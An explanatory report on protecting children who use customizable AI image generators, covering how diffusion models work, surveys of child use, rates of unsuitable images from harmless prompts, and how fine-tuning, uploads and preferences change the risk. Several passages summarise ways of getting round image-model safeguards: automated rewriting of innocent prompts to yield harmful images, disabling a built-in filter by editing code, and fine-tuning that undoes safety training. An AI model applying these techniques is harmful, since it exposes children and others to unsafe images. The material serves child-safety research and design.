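# Protecting Minors Using Customizable Image Generators: Age-Appropriate Design Rules and the Evidence

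## What are customizable image generators, and what risks do they pose to children?

A customizable image generator is an AI tool that makes or edits images and that users can adapt through reference photos, saved preferences, content settings or added training. The user types a short description, called a prompt, and the tool produces an image. Some generators are websites or phone apps, some are built into chatbots such as ChatGPT, and others are files that anyone can download and run on a home computer.

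Children (people under 18, unless a law named in the text sets another age) can be both users, who write prompts and see the results, and subjects, whose faces or bodies somebody puts into a picture. The main concern here is children as users, particularly accidental exposure, in which a child sees an unsuitable image they did not ask for. The hardest case to guard against is the harmless prompt, a request with nothing sexual, violent or otherwise unsuitable in its intent or wording.

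Children depicted in generated images have received more news coverage than children who make them. Nudification tools, which are designed to make fake nude or intimate images of real people, are the clearest example of the risk to those depicted. In *AI-generated child abuse material surges in Europe, data shows*, Trindade Pereira (2026) reported for Euronews that such material had increased. Nation.Cymru's *60% of children worried about AI being used to make inappropriate images* mentions the UK data regulator's formal probe into X and xAI over sexual deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok. Sometimes children make these images themselves. In a survey for UK Safer Internet Centre's *Smart tech, safe choices* (2026), 12% of 13- to 17-year-olds said they had seen people their age use AI to make sexual pictures or videos of others. Hundreds of students can see one picture passed around a school,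 so this figure is a poor guide to how many teenagers make such images. It does show why the law can't easily treat children who make images separately from children depicted in them, because a rule that stops a 14-year-old from making a fake nude of a classmate protects one child by restricting another.

### How a text-to-image system works

Most of the generators that researchers have studied are diffusion models, which learn to make pictures by learning to remove noise. Developers begin with a huge collection of images and captions, mostly from the web. At each training step the software takes one image and blends it with random static:

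noisy image = a × image + b × static, where a² + b² = 1

A small b leaves the picture lightly speckled, and a b close to 1 leaves almost nothing of it. The model receives the noisy image, the noise level and the caption, and estimates the noise that was added. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the squared difference between the estimated and actual noise. After enough repetitions, the weights hold a great deal of information about which shapes, colours, poses and clothes tend to go with which words.

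Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained the same model on image collections that differed only in size and in their share of unsafe images, from none to 9.6%. The more unsafe images a collection held, the more often the model produced them. This effect appeared only with adversarial prompts, which people write to provoke unsafe output, so the finding is mildly reassuring for children who use harmless prompts.

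A separate network, the text encoder, converts the caption into lists of numbers called embeddings, with similar numbers for phrases that have similar meanings. These embeddings are the only information the image model receives about the request. In the first versions of Stable Diffusion, an openly downloadable model that much of the research uses, the encoder reads at most 77 word-pieces and turns each into 768 numbers.

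To generate a new picture, the system starts from pure static. The model estimates the noise, the software subtracts part of it, and the cycle repeats, typically a few dozen times, until an image is left. One refinement makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. At each step the model produces two estimates, one with the prompt and one without, and the software exaggerates the difference between them:

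estimate used = without prompt + w × (with prompt − without prompt)

Stable Diffusion's usual value for w is about 7.5.

The starting static is random, so the same prompt gives a different picture each time, and a prompt that has produced suitable pictures for a whole class may produce an unsuitable one for one pupil. A prompt also leaves most of the picture open. "A girl at the beach" doesn't specify age, pose, camera angle or clothing, so the model fills those in from what usually accompanied such words in training. Newer products add a further stage. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a mode that can search the web and develop a basic prompt into a fully planned image, so some of the material that shapes the picture isn't written by the child.

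Commercial services filter both the prompt and the model's output. In the system card for its video tool Sora 2, OpenAI describes blocking generation if a classifier flags the prompt, and also checking the finished frames. A classifier is a smaller model that scores text or images for content such as sexual material, and the service chooses the score above which it blocks the content. If a harmless prompt produces a harmful image, the prompt filter has nothing to flag, so protection against accidental exposure depends on the model itself and the check of the finished image.

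### Four ways to customize one

Editing an uploaded photo is the most familiar form of customization. The user supplies a picture and describes a change, and the system generates a new version that keeps the rest. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), users can change an image's setting, style or composition while keeping more of its details than before. Version 2.5 also added templates and shared prompts, so one user can start from another's prompt. (OpenAI has since published a card for version 2.6.) Photo editing is also the form in which a child can most easily become the subject, since the uploaded photo can be of anybody.

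Saved preferences are a less visible form of customization. Midjourney, a subscription image service, has users choose between pairs of pictures and then adjusts later results toward their preferences. General chatbots similarly use memory to carry details from one conversation into the next. *Talking to machines*, a survey report from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, lists memory and personalisation among the features that increasingly blur the line between AI assistants and AI companions. It also found that 32% of the children who used an assistant or a companion had shared personal or potentially sensitive information with it.

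Content settings change what a service will show. xAI's Grok Imagine, for example, launched in August 2025 with a "spicy" option for sexual material. Such a setting can protect children if the strict option is the default and only adults can change it, so the service must be able to tell who is an adult.

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller set of images, perhaps twenty photos of one face or a few hundred drawings in one style. Changing every weight takes a lot of computing power, so most hobbyists instead train an adapter, often called a LoRA, which adds a small correction to some of the weights without changing the originals. For a grid of 768 by 768 weights, about 590,000 numbers, a typical adapter stores two strips of 768 by 8, about 12,000 numbers in total, and multiplies them together to get a correction for the whole grid. The resulting file is small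 enough to share easily, and the website Civitai hosts adapters that users have made for Stable Diffusion and other open models. An adapter can unintentionally weaken a model's safety. Friedrich and colleagues found that fine-tuning even on entirely safe images undid some of the benefit of a cleaned training set.

Few children are likely to use all four. EU Kids Online (2026), a European research network, interviewed teenagers for *European Children's Use and Understanding of Generative AI* and found that most had only the free versions of AI services. These versions limit which features and settings they can use, including some protective settings, such as controls over their own data.

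### Changing the model or guarding the product

Providers can reduce unsuitable images by changing the model or by adding safeguards around it. Model-level mitigations change the training data, weights or generation process so that the model is less likely to produce unsafe images. Product-level safeguards, such as prompt filters, image filters, default settings and age checks, leave the model unchanged.

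*SafeText* (2025), an example of work on the model, retrains the text encoder so that the embeddings of unsafe prompts change greatly while those of safe prompts barely change. A request for pornography then produces a picture of something else, and ordinary requests produce much the same images as before. This design is sensible for its purpose, but it deliberately leaves the handling of harmless prompts almost unchanged, so any risk of accidental exposure in the original model probably remains. Much of the technical literature also aims to stop people who want unsafe images, and its results do not automatically apply to children who ask for something harmless, such as a ten-year-old who wants a picture of a mermaid.

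The two approaches also fail in different ways. A product-level safeguard is quick to change and can treat a child's account more strictly than an adult's, but it is part of the service and may be lost when someone runs the model elsewhere. Stable Diffusion's first public release came with an image filter that users could switch off by editing a line or two of code. A model-level mitigation is copied along with the model file, but fine-tuning can undo it. Cleaning the training data is also not enough by itself. Friedrich and colleagues removed every training image that any of four automated judges had flagged, and still got some unsafe output under adversarial prompts.

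### Three kinds of law

A single image generator can be subject to three kinds of regulation: design codes, online safety laws and AI laws. Design codes govern how companies build services that children are likely to use, and they usually rest on data protection or consumer law. For example, the UK's Age Appropriate Design Code, or Children's Code, has 15 standards and is overseen by the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Online safety laws require services to assess and reduce the risk that users will meet illegal or harmful content. The UK, Ireland, Australia and Singapore have such laws, and the EU has its Digital Services Act. AI laws, of which the EU's AI Act is the best known, place duties on those who develop or deploy an AI system. 5Rights Foundation's *Children & AI Design Code*, a voluntary code from a British children's charity, credits measures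 of all three kinds with forcing significant redesign of products. Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2026) announced research on chatbots, including ChatGPT and Grok, in connection with Ofcom's duties under the UK's Online Safety Act.

### How many children use them

The newest figures are from the UK and cover chatbots in general, many of which now make pictures. Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act, published *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* on 24 November 2026. Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026) reports that Ofcom surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 in August and September 2026, and that 81% of those who go online had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* puts the adult share at 64% and reports that 35% of the child users used a chatbot daily,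 but it gives the age band for the 81% as 11 to 17.

Only six months earlier, Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026) had reported that 56% of 8- to 17-year-olds used AI. Growth may explain part of the gap, but survey wording also matters a great deal. UK Safer Internet Centre's 97% figure included the use of voice assistants and AI summaries in search engines. Children are also often unsure what counts as AI. Ofcom found in May that many did not seem to distinguish one AI tool from another, and LSE's *New report underlines how AI is already a major part of childhood* (2026) reports that children often encounter generative AI without choosing it, in a messaging or search service they already had.

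Image generation has received less attention, and the surveys that cover it date mainly from 2025. Besides EU Kids Online and UK Safer Internet Centre, the main source is the Pew Research Center's survey of American teenagers. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that "about four-in-ten" of them use AI to generate images, and Courthouse News gives the figure as 38% in *Survey: Teens proving savvy about AI*.

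| Survey | Children | Fieldwork | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Kids Online | 25,592, aged 9–16, 17 European countries | 2025 | Made images or videos with generative AI in the past month | 16% |
| UK Safer Internet Centre | 2,018, aged 8–17, UK | November 2025 | Use AI to make or edit music, videos or pictures | 34% |
| McClain and colleagues | 1,458, aged 13–17, US | September–October 2025 | Have used chatbots to create or edit images or videos | 38% |

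The European figure is the narrowest and most useful because it covers a single month and excludes music. It ranges from 6% in Malta and 7% in Ireland to 24% in Portugal. In the Czech part of the study, IRTIS, a research team at Masaryk University, found boys slightly more likely than girls to make images.

Even so, 16% may be too low for younger children. In the British survey, 36% of 8- to 12-year-olds said they used AI in photo-editing apps at least weekly, compared with 40% of teenagers. The 36% figure is higher than the share of all children who said they used AI to make or edit music, videos or pictures, so some of them probably don't think of retouching a selfie as making an image with AI. Parents' reports are no more reliable. The Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank, cites a 2026 Common Sense Media survey in the EU in which 27% of young people said they created images or videos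 with AI, while 47% of parents believed their children did.

None of these figures measures accidental exposure. The closest comes from eSafety, which surveyed 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17 in February and March 2026. A fifth of those who had used an AI assistant or companion had had a potentially inappropriate or harmful interaction with it. That share does not separate images from conversation, or replies the child sought from unsolicited ones. Surveys of wider internet use do cover images. In the later comparative study from EU Kids Online (2026), 40% of 10- to 16-year-olds had come across gory or violent images online, from any source. Evidence on generated images in particular has to come from tests of the generators.

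## How often do harmless prompts produce unsuitable images?

The best current estimate is that about 1% of the images an unfiltered model produces from harmless prompts are unsuitable, though the software that judged the images may have wrongly flagged many of those. The estimate comes from an experiment on training data by Friedrich and colleagues, which included a set of ordinary prompts. Nobody appears to have published a comparable figure for the filtered products that most children use.

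### One model, seven training sets

Friedrich and colleagues trained seven versions of an image model with 1.2 billion weights on collections of 100,000 to about 8 million images. Each version made one image for each of the same 10,000 prompts. A thousand prompts were safe, and the other 9,000 were adversarial, split evenly across nine categories such as nudity, violence, self-harm, and weapons or drugs. The main classifier was LlavaGuard, a model that labels images safe or unsafe, and three other classifiers rescored the results.

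The table gives the unsafe rate for the four versions with the largest training sets. This rate is the share of generated images that a given judge, here LlavaGuard, marks as unsafe.

| Unsafe share of training images | Safe prompts | Adversarial prompts | All 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% | 18.3% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 0.9% | 22.8% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 28.2% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 0.5% | 29.2% | 26.4% |

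The training data made no visible difference with safe prompts. LlavaGuard flagged 71 of 7,000 images across all seven versions, or between 5 and 15 of the 1,000 images from each version. Both the lowest and the highest count came from versions trained on 9.6% unsafe images, so chance probably explains most of the spread. But a thousand prompts per version is a small sample for such a rare event, so a real difference of half a percentage point could easily have gone undetected.

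Nine-tenths of the prompts in the whole set were attempts to get something unsafe, so the more striking rise across that set, from 16.6% to 26.4%, mostly reflects what people who want unsafe images can get. The same is true of the experiment's other results. The rate was still 13.6% when every training image that any judge had flagged was removed. It was 23.1% when the model was trained on filtered real web photos instead of AI-generated pictures. Replacing the usual text encoder with SafeCLIP, which its developers had trained to unlearn unsafe content, lowered the rate for the cleanest training set from 16.6% to 9.6%. Fine-tuning the cleanest version on about 3,000 attractive pictures, all of which the four judges had passed, raised its rate from 16.6% to 25.3%. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that a model can assemble an unsafe picture from parts that were each harmless in training. These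 results don't show whether fine-tuning also makes harmless prompts riskier.

Most published rates are for harmful prompts. For instance, *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports unsafe content for 46% of hate-speech prompts and 34.5% of self-harm prompts on five open models. These figures give almost no indication of how often a child who asks for a picture of a horse would get an unsuitable image.

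Friedrich and colleagues also ran their prompts through 17 models released between October 2022 and early 2026. The unsafe rate rose by about 6 points a year, with hate and self-harm rising fastest and nudity staying flat. A model that is better at drawing what people ask for will also score worse on a test made up mostly of unsafe requests, so the rise doesn't by itself show that image generators are becoming more dangerous for everybody.

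Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, found good evidence for that explanation. They took 50 crude prompts from the message board 4chan and wrote a clean version of each. Two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 produced garbled pictures between 66% and 80% of the time, about as often for the clean prompts as for the crude ones. Five models that combine language and image generation garbled at most 5.5% of their pictures. An automated judge rated 99.4% of the garbled pictures made from crude prompts as safe, so some older models look safe partly because they fail to draw the request. Better understanding could well reduce the risk from harmless prompts, since fewer pictures would stray from what the child described, but neither team tested that.

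### What 1% would mean for one child

A rate per image sounds small until a child makes a lot of images. If each image has a chance p of being unsuitable, and the images are independent of one another, the chance of at least one unsuitable image among n is:

chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each image made from a harmless prompt has a 1% chance of being unsuitable, the chance of getting at least one unsuitable image is 3.9% after 4 images, 18% after 20 and 63% after 100. In a class of 30 pupils who make four images each, the chance that at least one pupil gets an unsuitable image is 70%.

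These are illustrations, and their assumption of independence is wrong because some prompts are much more likely than others to produce unsafe images. Friedrich and colleagues took 256 of their prompts and made 16 images from each. For 57% of the prompts no image was unsafe, for 40% some were, and for 2% all were. Most of these prompts were adversarial, but harmless prompts probably differ too, with "a girl at the beach" more likely than "a red tractor" to produce an unsuitable image.

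If 2% of harmless prompts produce an unsuitable image half the time and the rest never do, the average is still 1% per image. A child who makes 100 images by trying 25 prompts four times each has a 38% chance of seeing at least one unsuitable image, compared with 63% under the simple formula, which treats every image as an independent 1% risk. A child who makes all 100 from a single prompt has about a 2% chance of seeing any, but a child who does will see about 50. When failures cluster in a few prompts, fewer children see unsuitable images, but those who do see more of them. Clustering also makes the problem easier to fix, because a provider who finds the bad prompts can deal with them directly.

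Commercial filters also lower the rate, and Friedrich and colleagues measured a model without any. If filtering brought the rate down to 0.1%, the chance of at least one unsuitable image in 100 independent images would be about 10%, and at 0.01% it would be about 1%. Without the provider's data, any estimate of a given product's rate is guesswork.

### How far to trust an automated judge

Friedrich and colleagues describe the 1% as "classifier noise level", and a little arithmetic shows why. A judge's recall is the share of unsafe images that it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of acceptable images that it wrongly flags. Then:

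share flagged = recall × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

An automated judge with a false positive rate of 1% would flag 1% of the images from a model that never made an unsafe one. If the false positive rate were 0.5% and recall 80%, a flagged share of 1% would imply a true rate of unsafe images of about 0.6%. Automated judging therefore works badly for measuring accidental exposure, which is rare. It works reasonably well for comparing models on adversarial prompts, where a fifth of the images may be unsafe and a few errors hardly matter.

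The classifiers also disagree on how many images are unsafe. For the output of the model with the cleanest training data, the four classifiers gave unsafe rates from 9.2% to 19.3%. The gap was wider for the 7.94 million training images, from 1.2% with LlavaGuard to 12.8% with LlamaGuard-3. LlamaGuard-3 flagged by far the most training images but gave one of the two lowest unsafe rates for the model's output, so treating some classifiers as strict and others as lenient would not correct for the differences.

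Comparisons with human judgments are only slightly more reassuring. In *ShieldCLIP* (2026), automatic labels matched the majority view of three annotators on 81% of 1,000 images. Half of those images carried an unsafe label, so the result is a poor guide to how often the same software would wrongly flag harmless images.

Even a perfect classifier of unsafe images would not determine whether an image is suitable for a nine-year-old. LlavaGuard's categories cover weapons, drugs and disasters as well as sex and violence, and weapons accounted for 37.5% of the training images it flagged, more than nudity did. Some of those weapon images might be fine for a child who asks for a pirate. A photorealistic image of a woman in a bikini, however, may pass a nudity filter and still be unsuitable for a child.

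*SPOT* (2026) uses a stricter standard. Its judge is instructed to pass only images suitable for a children's picture book and to mark anything doubtful as unsafe. That judge would probably flag well over 1% of ordinary output, including many images that most parents of a 15-year-old would accept.

People also disagree about which images are unsafe. *Just a strange pic* (2025) studied how people from different backgrounds rate generated images. Its annotators were told that the task was highly subjective and asked to draw on their own values and experience. The share of images rated unsafe therefore depends partly on who set the judge's rules, and an estimate of children's exposure would need separate rules for different ages.

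### Warnings from 2024 and a case from a classroom

In December 2023, according to Windows Central, the engineer Shane Jones warned his employer, Microsoft, about sexual and violent pictures from its image generator, Copilot Designer, which used OpenAI's DALL-E 3. In March 2024 he wrote to the US Federal Trade Commission and to Microsoft's board. In his letter, which Fortune (2024) quoted, he said one of the most concerning risks was that the product added harmful content even when the request was benign. ABC 17 News' *Microsoft engineer sounds alarm on AI image-generator to US officials* gives his example of the prompt "car accident", which on its own tended to produce a sexualized image of a woman. CNN reported that he also objected to Microsoft marketing the tool as safe for children.

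Microsoft replied that it had recommended its internal reporting channels to Jones. The broadcaster CNBC produced similar images with the tool, so the problem was not limited to Jones's account. However, his examples cannot be used to estimate how often the tool produces such images, because he had spent months deliberately looking for failures.

*ART* (2024), a paper by Guanlin Li and colleagues on protecting ordinary users, was published two months later and does give a rate for harmless prompts. For a baseline test, the researchers took 255 captions from a standard collection of everyday photos and kept the 248 that four text classifiers labeled safe. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5, with no filter, to make five images from each caption. Six image classifiers then checked the results and flagged at least one image for 16 of the captions (6.5%).

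The classifiers raised 24 flags in all, so they flagged between 16 and 24 of the 1,240 images, or 1.3% to 1.9%. Friedrich and colleagues found a similar rate two years later with a different model, different prompts and mostly different judges. Half of the flags came from one broad classifier of "inappropriate" images, while the two classifiers designed to catch not-safe-for-work pictures raised only one between them. Li and colleagues attributed the result mainly to the classifiers' sensitivity, which fits the view that much of the 1% is noise.

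The paper's main result, which looks far more alarming, comes from prompts designed to produce harmful images. The researchers built a pair of language models that starts from "a pic of a cat" and rewrites it over 50 rounds, steering toward a harmful category while keeping the wording innocent. Depending on the version of Stable Diffusion, 56% to 63% of the resulting prompts produced at least one flagged image out of five. One prompt used ketchup to stand in for blood, and others named Eve to get a nude. Some of the prompts also worked on DALL-E 3 and Midjourney, which had filters. Because the prompts were steered toward harm, they don't count as harmless in the sense used here, and the percentages do not apply to ordinary users.

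The kind of failure Jones described has since occurred in software made for schools. In December 2025, a Los Angeles teacher asked a class of fourth graders, mostly nine or ten years old, to make a cover for a book report on Pippi Longstocking, by hand or with AI. One girl asked Adobe Express for Education for "long stockings a red headed girl with braids sticking straight out", and the tool returned sexualized pictures of women in lingerie and bikinis, according to CalMatters' *AI images scandalized a California elementary school*.

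Other parents tried the same prompt on their children's school laptops and got similar results. At 1% per image, several families would have been very unlikely to see the same failure so quickly, so the rate for this prompt must have been much higher, presumably because "long stockings" so often accompanied lingerie in the training images. Adobe said it had made changes within 24 hours of hearing about the problem, but did not answer CalMatters' questions about how it had vetted the tool. A quick fix helps the next child who types those words but does little for a child who finds a different bad prompt, and a company can't count on parents to report every one.

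### Tests with child accounts

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, comes closest to providing an independent check on live products. According to its *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, testers simulate how young people use a product, with prompts modelled on the questions children and teenagers raise, and add some industry benchmarks. The testers do not observe real children using the products.

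Common Sense Media's *Google's Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* (2025) rated both the under-13 and teen versions of Google's chatbot "High Risk" and described them as adult products with some safety features added. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) also rated the classroom version, Gemini K–12, "High", partly because it treats a sixth grader, aged about 11, the same as a student about to leave school. In October 2025, Common Sense Media (2025) rated ChatGPT "High Risk" for teenagers, though it credited new controls that let parents manage access to image generation. It gave OpenAI's video tool Sora 2, which had made cheerful, playful videos about suicidal thoughts and eating disorders, its worst rating, "Unacceptable".

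Common Sense Media's assessment of Grok is the most detailed one that covers images. Between November 2025 and January 2026, its testers used accounts for ages 13 to 17 on the app, the website and X. They tried chat, image generation and video generation, with Kids Mode on and off, and avoided sophisticated tricks that most teenagers wouldn't know. The website did not check ages, and the app relied on whatever age the user typed in, so a teenager could easily reach the adult version.

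The "Unacceptable" rating seems well founded as a judgment on Grok's protections for teenagers, but it is weaker evidence about accidental exposure. The failures that the assessment lists under Kids Mode mainly involve language, such as biased replies and sexually violent wording, and the worst findings about images concern fake nudes of real people, which someone had requested. The rating also combines many features of the product, so a parent can't use it to estimate how often a child will get unsuitable images.

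Surveys of teenagers don't show how often harmless prompts produce unsuitable images. In a Common Sense Media (2026) survey of 1,314 Americans aged 13 to 17, nearly half said they had seen AI-generated explicit material, and almost a quarter said they had seen it depicting themselves or someone they knew. The material could have come from a classmate, a website or a social media feed as easily as from the teenager's own harmless prompt.

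No study has measured what children see when they use image generators. Providers could measure this most directly by having people review a random sample of the images made on children's accounts, while protecting the children's privacy. Outsiders could make n independent images from typical children's prompts. If none were unsuitable, the true rate for such prompts would very likely be below 3/n. CSBA's *New risk assessment of AI features included in Google Search*, from an association of California school boards, describes a July 2026 test of written answers in which researchers posed as an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old and ran more than 2,600 searches. If human reviewers found nothing unsuitable in the results of the same number of image requests, the rate would very likely be below about 0.12%, low enough to rule out the 1% figure for that product.

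## How does customization change the risk?

The estimate of about 1% for harmless prompts applies to models as their developers trained them, and customization can raise or lower an individual child's risk. The best evidence of an increase is for added training, which can weaken a model's safety even when the new pictures are innocent. Uploaded photos mainly create a different problem, because a real child may appear in the image. Nobody appears to have measured the effect of saved preferences.

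### Why added training can undo safety

The two strips of numbers in an adapter, B and A, multiply together to give a correction to a grid of original weights, W. The new grid is:

W′ = W + BA

B usually starts as all zeros, so the adapter has no effect until training begins. Training adjusts B and A until the model can reproduce the new pictures, while W stays fixed. Users can scale BA to change the strength of the effect and add several adapters at once, such as one for a cartoon style and one for a face.

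Many safety methods also work by changing weights. Suppose a developer's safety training changed the original weights W₀ to W₀ + S. A user who then adds an adapter gets:

W′ = W₀ + S + BA

Ordinary adapter training does nothing to protect S. The software scores the model only on how well it predicts the noise in the new pictures, so a correction that happens to cancel part of S carries no penalty. Safety training also tends to suppress what a model learned about unsafe images without fully erasing it, so a small correction may be enough to bring some of it back.

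In *SaLoRA*, Li, Si and colleagues (2025) examined this process in language models by comparing safety-related features before and after adapter training. They designed an adapter with a fixed safety module that preserves the earlier behaviour. Image models work differently, so this is only indirect support.

Tests on image models also suggest that further training can weaken safety measures. *SPQR* (2025) gives examples, for four safety methods, of a previously safe model producing harmful or explicit pictures after training on harmless ones. It calls the person who does this an "unintentional attacker", such as a company that adds a style adapter at a customer's request. *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025) examined models that researchers had edited to remove unsafe content. Of 43 images rated safe after the edit, 12 moved to another category after further training.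 The built-in image filter also triggered less often in cases where it should have. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with the larger rise in unsafe output that Friedrich and colleagues found after fine-tuning on safe pictures.

It is still unclear how much this matters for harmless prompts. But a company that uses an adapter to add a storybook style to a children's drawing app would be unwise to rely on safety tests of the original model, because the adapter has changed the weights since those tests.

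### Standard models and community fine-tunes

*Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* compared three standard open models with two community versions, AbsoluteReality and Juggernaut-XL. Both community versions are full fine-tunes, meaning their makers retrained the whole model instead of adding an adapter. They circulate on sites such as Civitai, and their makers advertise that the models can produce sexual images.

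The researchers had a language model rewrite captions from news photos as crude, explicit requests in five categories. They turned off the external safety filters and generated images from both the original and the rewritten captions. Eight people then rated a sample of 1,500 images, and each image received at least four ratings. Even a "mild" problem counted as unsafe. Gore prompts had the highest unsafe rate, 89.2%, followed by sexual prompts at 47.6%. The rate for harmful stereotypes was 43.6%, between the rates given earlier for hate speech and self-harm.

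The researchers made these prompts unsafe on purpose, so the rates are useful for comparing models but do not measure accidental exposure. The table shows how often each model produced sexual images from the sexual prompts, according to the human raters and to OpenAI's moderation tool, which scored the full set of images.

| Model | Type | Human raters | OpenAI's tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | Standard | 66% | 10.4% |
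| AbsoluteReality | Community | 54% | 45.8% |
| Juggernaut-XL | Community | 50% | 32.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Standard | 36% | 10.4% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Standard | 32% | 10.6% |

The paper concludes that community fine-tunes are especially likely to produce sexual images. Results from the automated tool strongly support this, but human raters found the highest rate in a standard model, FLUX.1-dev. The tool may mainly catch the most explicit images. In the human-rated sample, it caught only 30.4% of the sexual images, though nearly all the images it flagged were sexual. If so, FLUX.1-dev often makes sexual images, and the community models make more explicit ones. The tool may also be worse at recognizing sexual images in FLUX.1-dev's style.

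The fairest comparison is between Juggernaut-XL and Stable Diffusion XL, the model it was built from. Human raters marked 25 of 50 images from Juggernaut-XL as sexual, compared with 16 of 50 from Stable Diffusion XL. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in fifteen, so the human ratings alone are weak evidence. But automated flags were also three times as common for Juggernaut-XL, so the fine-tuning probably increased sexual output.

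The original news captions served as a harmless control. At most one of 50 images from each model contained sexual content, and the moderation tool flagged 0.2% of AbsoluteReality's images and none from the other models. So a model that readily produces pornography on request doesn't necessarily produce it in response to harmless prompts. But news captions are quite unlike children's prompts, and 50 images per model is far too few to rule out a difference of a percentage point or two.

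### Uploaded photos

When a user uploads a photo, the system starts from a real picture instead of pure static. One common method mixes the photo with static, similar to what happens in training, and then removes the static while following the new prompt. The more static the software adds, the more of the photo the model can redraw, up to nearly all of it. Many newer systems instead give the model the photo as a reference alongside the prompt.

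With either method, the model has to fill in whatever the photo doesn't show. A school portrait usually stops at the shoulders, so if a 12-year-old uploads one and asks to be shown standing on a beach, the model has to generate the rest of the body and its clothing. The result could be an unsuitable picture of a real child, even though the request was harmless. The 12-year-old could also upload a portrait of a classmate who knows nothing about it.

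The photo is also personal data, because it shows an identifiable person. That gives the provider duties toward both the child in the picture and the child who uploaded it. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists a setting that lets OpenAI use a teenager's conversations to improve its models. The setting is on by default for teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's, and its description doesn't treat uploaded photos separately.

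OpenAI lets teenagers upload photos and relies on checks and warnings. Its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes reminders not to share private or sensitive images, which may appear before some uploads, according to OpenAI's *Images in ChatGPT*. These reminders may make teenagers think about their own privacy, but they seem less likely to protect a classmate whose photo is uploaded.

For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI checks the uploaded picture, the picture and prompt together, and the finished image. In a test with prompts designed to break its rules, 1.09% of attempts with the main version of the model produced an unsafe image that the system would have shown to the user. For sexual prompts the figure was 0.52%, and the safeguards blocked 89.1% of attempts. A mixed category that includes image-based requests had a rate of 1.64%. These are good results against deliberate misuse,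 but the test counted violations of OpenAI's general policies, and an image that breaks none of them may still be unsuitable for a ten-year-old.

Google is more restrictive in schools. It lets pupils under 18 make images and refine them with follow-up requests, but not edit them directly or use uploaded photos (*Users of all ages can now generate images in the Gemini app*, 2025). Removing these features protects classmates better than filtering their use, because it doesn't rely on a classifier being right. It does little to prevent accidental exposure, which can happen with only a text prompt.

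### Saved preferences

Saved preferences may make a child's harmless request riskier by adding to the instructions the model receives. A chatbot's memory can turn "draw my bedroom" into a longer prompt that mentions the user's hobbies and favourite films. On Midjourney, a teenager who has often picked dark horror images might ask for a castle and get a frightening picture.

Google's Gemini draws on more personal material than most image generators. *New ways to create personalized images in the Gemini app* (Google, 2026) introduced images based on personal context and Google Photos in April, initially for paying subscribers. In June, *The Gemini app is bringing personalized image creation to more users* (Sharon, 2026) announced that eligible Americans could use the feature for free. With the user's permission, Gemini uses data from Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search, so a user can type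 "design my dream house" without supplying the details. It can also fetch pictures of the user from Google Photos without an upload. If a child can use this feature, a ban on uploads therefore no longer keeps the child's photos out of generated images.

Users have to opt in to Gemini's personalized image generation. The Next Web's *Google makes Gemini’s personalized image generation free for all US users* reports that a "sources" button shows which personal data shaped each picture. The button could help a parent work out why an image went wrong, but only after the child has seen it. On a shared family account, the search history that shapes a child's picture may be an adult's.

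No published test seems to show whether any of this makes unsuitable images more common. Preferences could just as easily make them rarer, for example if a child has consistently chosen gentle cartoons. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) uses profiles to adjust a model's safety limits for each user. A provider could measure the effect by running the same harmless prompts through accounts with different histories. Reliably detecting a rise in unsuitable images from 1% to 2% would take about 2,300 images from each type of account, which is a small number for a large company.

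### Content settings and age limits

ChatGPT and Gemini treat teenagers quite differently. The table covers making images from text and working with existing pictures.

| Account | Making images | Editing images or using photos | Who controls access |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, teenager linked to a parent | On by default | On by default | The parent |
| Gemini, school account, under 18 | Available | No direct editing or uploads | The school |
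| Gemini, personal account, under 18 | Not available in April 2026, unclear since June in the US | No editing | Google |

ChatGPT places users in its teen version if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18. OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* describes the main content setting, which is on by default for teenagers. It makes the chatbot more cautious about content such as graphic violence, sexual roleplay and extreme beauty standards. Teenagers cannot turn it off, but a parent whose account is linked to theirs may be able to. OpenAI says the setting doesn't guarantee that every response will be appropriate.

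Parents can also turn off image generation or saved memories, both of which are normally on. But a teenager can end a ban on image generation by unlinking the accounts, which they can do at any time. The parent is notified but loses control of the settings. The content setting probably stays on after unlinking, because it belongs to the teen version. It turns off automatically if ChatGPT classifies the user as an adult, and OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* acknowledges that the predictions are not perfect.

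Gemini's rules for personal accounts are harder to establish, so parents can hardly be expected to know them. In April 2026, Google's *Generate & edit images with Gemini Apps* barred under-18s from making or editing images. The Next Web reported that the June launch let Americans aged 13 and over create personalized images but still limited editing to adults. Engadget's *Google expands personalized intelligence to Gemini app image creation* reported that the same launch covered only users aged 18 or older, "as best we can tell".

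School accounts have clearer limits, but an administrator who wants to stop pupils making images has to turn off the whole Gemini app for them, including its help with writing and homework. Google warns schools that its filters "aren't perfect".

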